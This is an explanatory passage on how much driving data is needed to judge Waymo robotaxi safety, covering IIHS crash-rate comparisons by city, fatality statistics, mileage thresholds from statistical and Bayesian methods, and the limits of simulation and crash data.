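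An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The results varied a lot between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

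Only about 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with about 5.7% in the human benchmark. Part of the gap could be due to chance or differences in reporting, but it is a reason not to use human ratios to predict a robotaxi's death rate from precursors. The human ratio would have been too pessimistic for Waymo and could be too optimistic for another system.

Waymo's mileage is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another vehicle. Waymo was probably not to blame, but human death rates include such crashes too. With one death, the test without a prior requires about 435 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference with Zhao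 and colleagues' 90% prior belief would require about 1.6 billion.

If that was the only death, the data so far rule out a rate above about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is higher than the national rate of 1.09, but the national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds that only a robotaxi would cause.

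The mileage also combines many versions of the software. If Waymo could be only 80% sure that a new version was no worse than the last, it would need the 170 million extra miles in Zhao and colleagues' example. Phoenix and San Francisco, its two largest markets, together added about 52 million miles in the first half of 2026, so they would take about 19 months to drive that far. Waymo relies on a separate safety review of each release, so confidence in the newest version still rests largely on prior knowledge. The company has also driven too little on freeways to compare its crash rates there, and it paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

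Even on city streets, it is uncertain whether Waymo's cars have fewer of the rarer kinds of crash than human drivers. They were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13 for human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crash data also leave out some dangerous behaviour, such as the illegal passes that led to the school-bus recall, because it didn't cause a crash.
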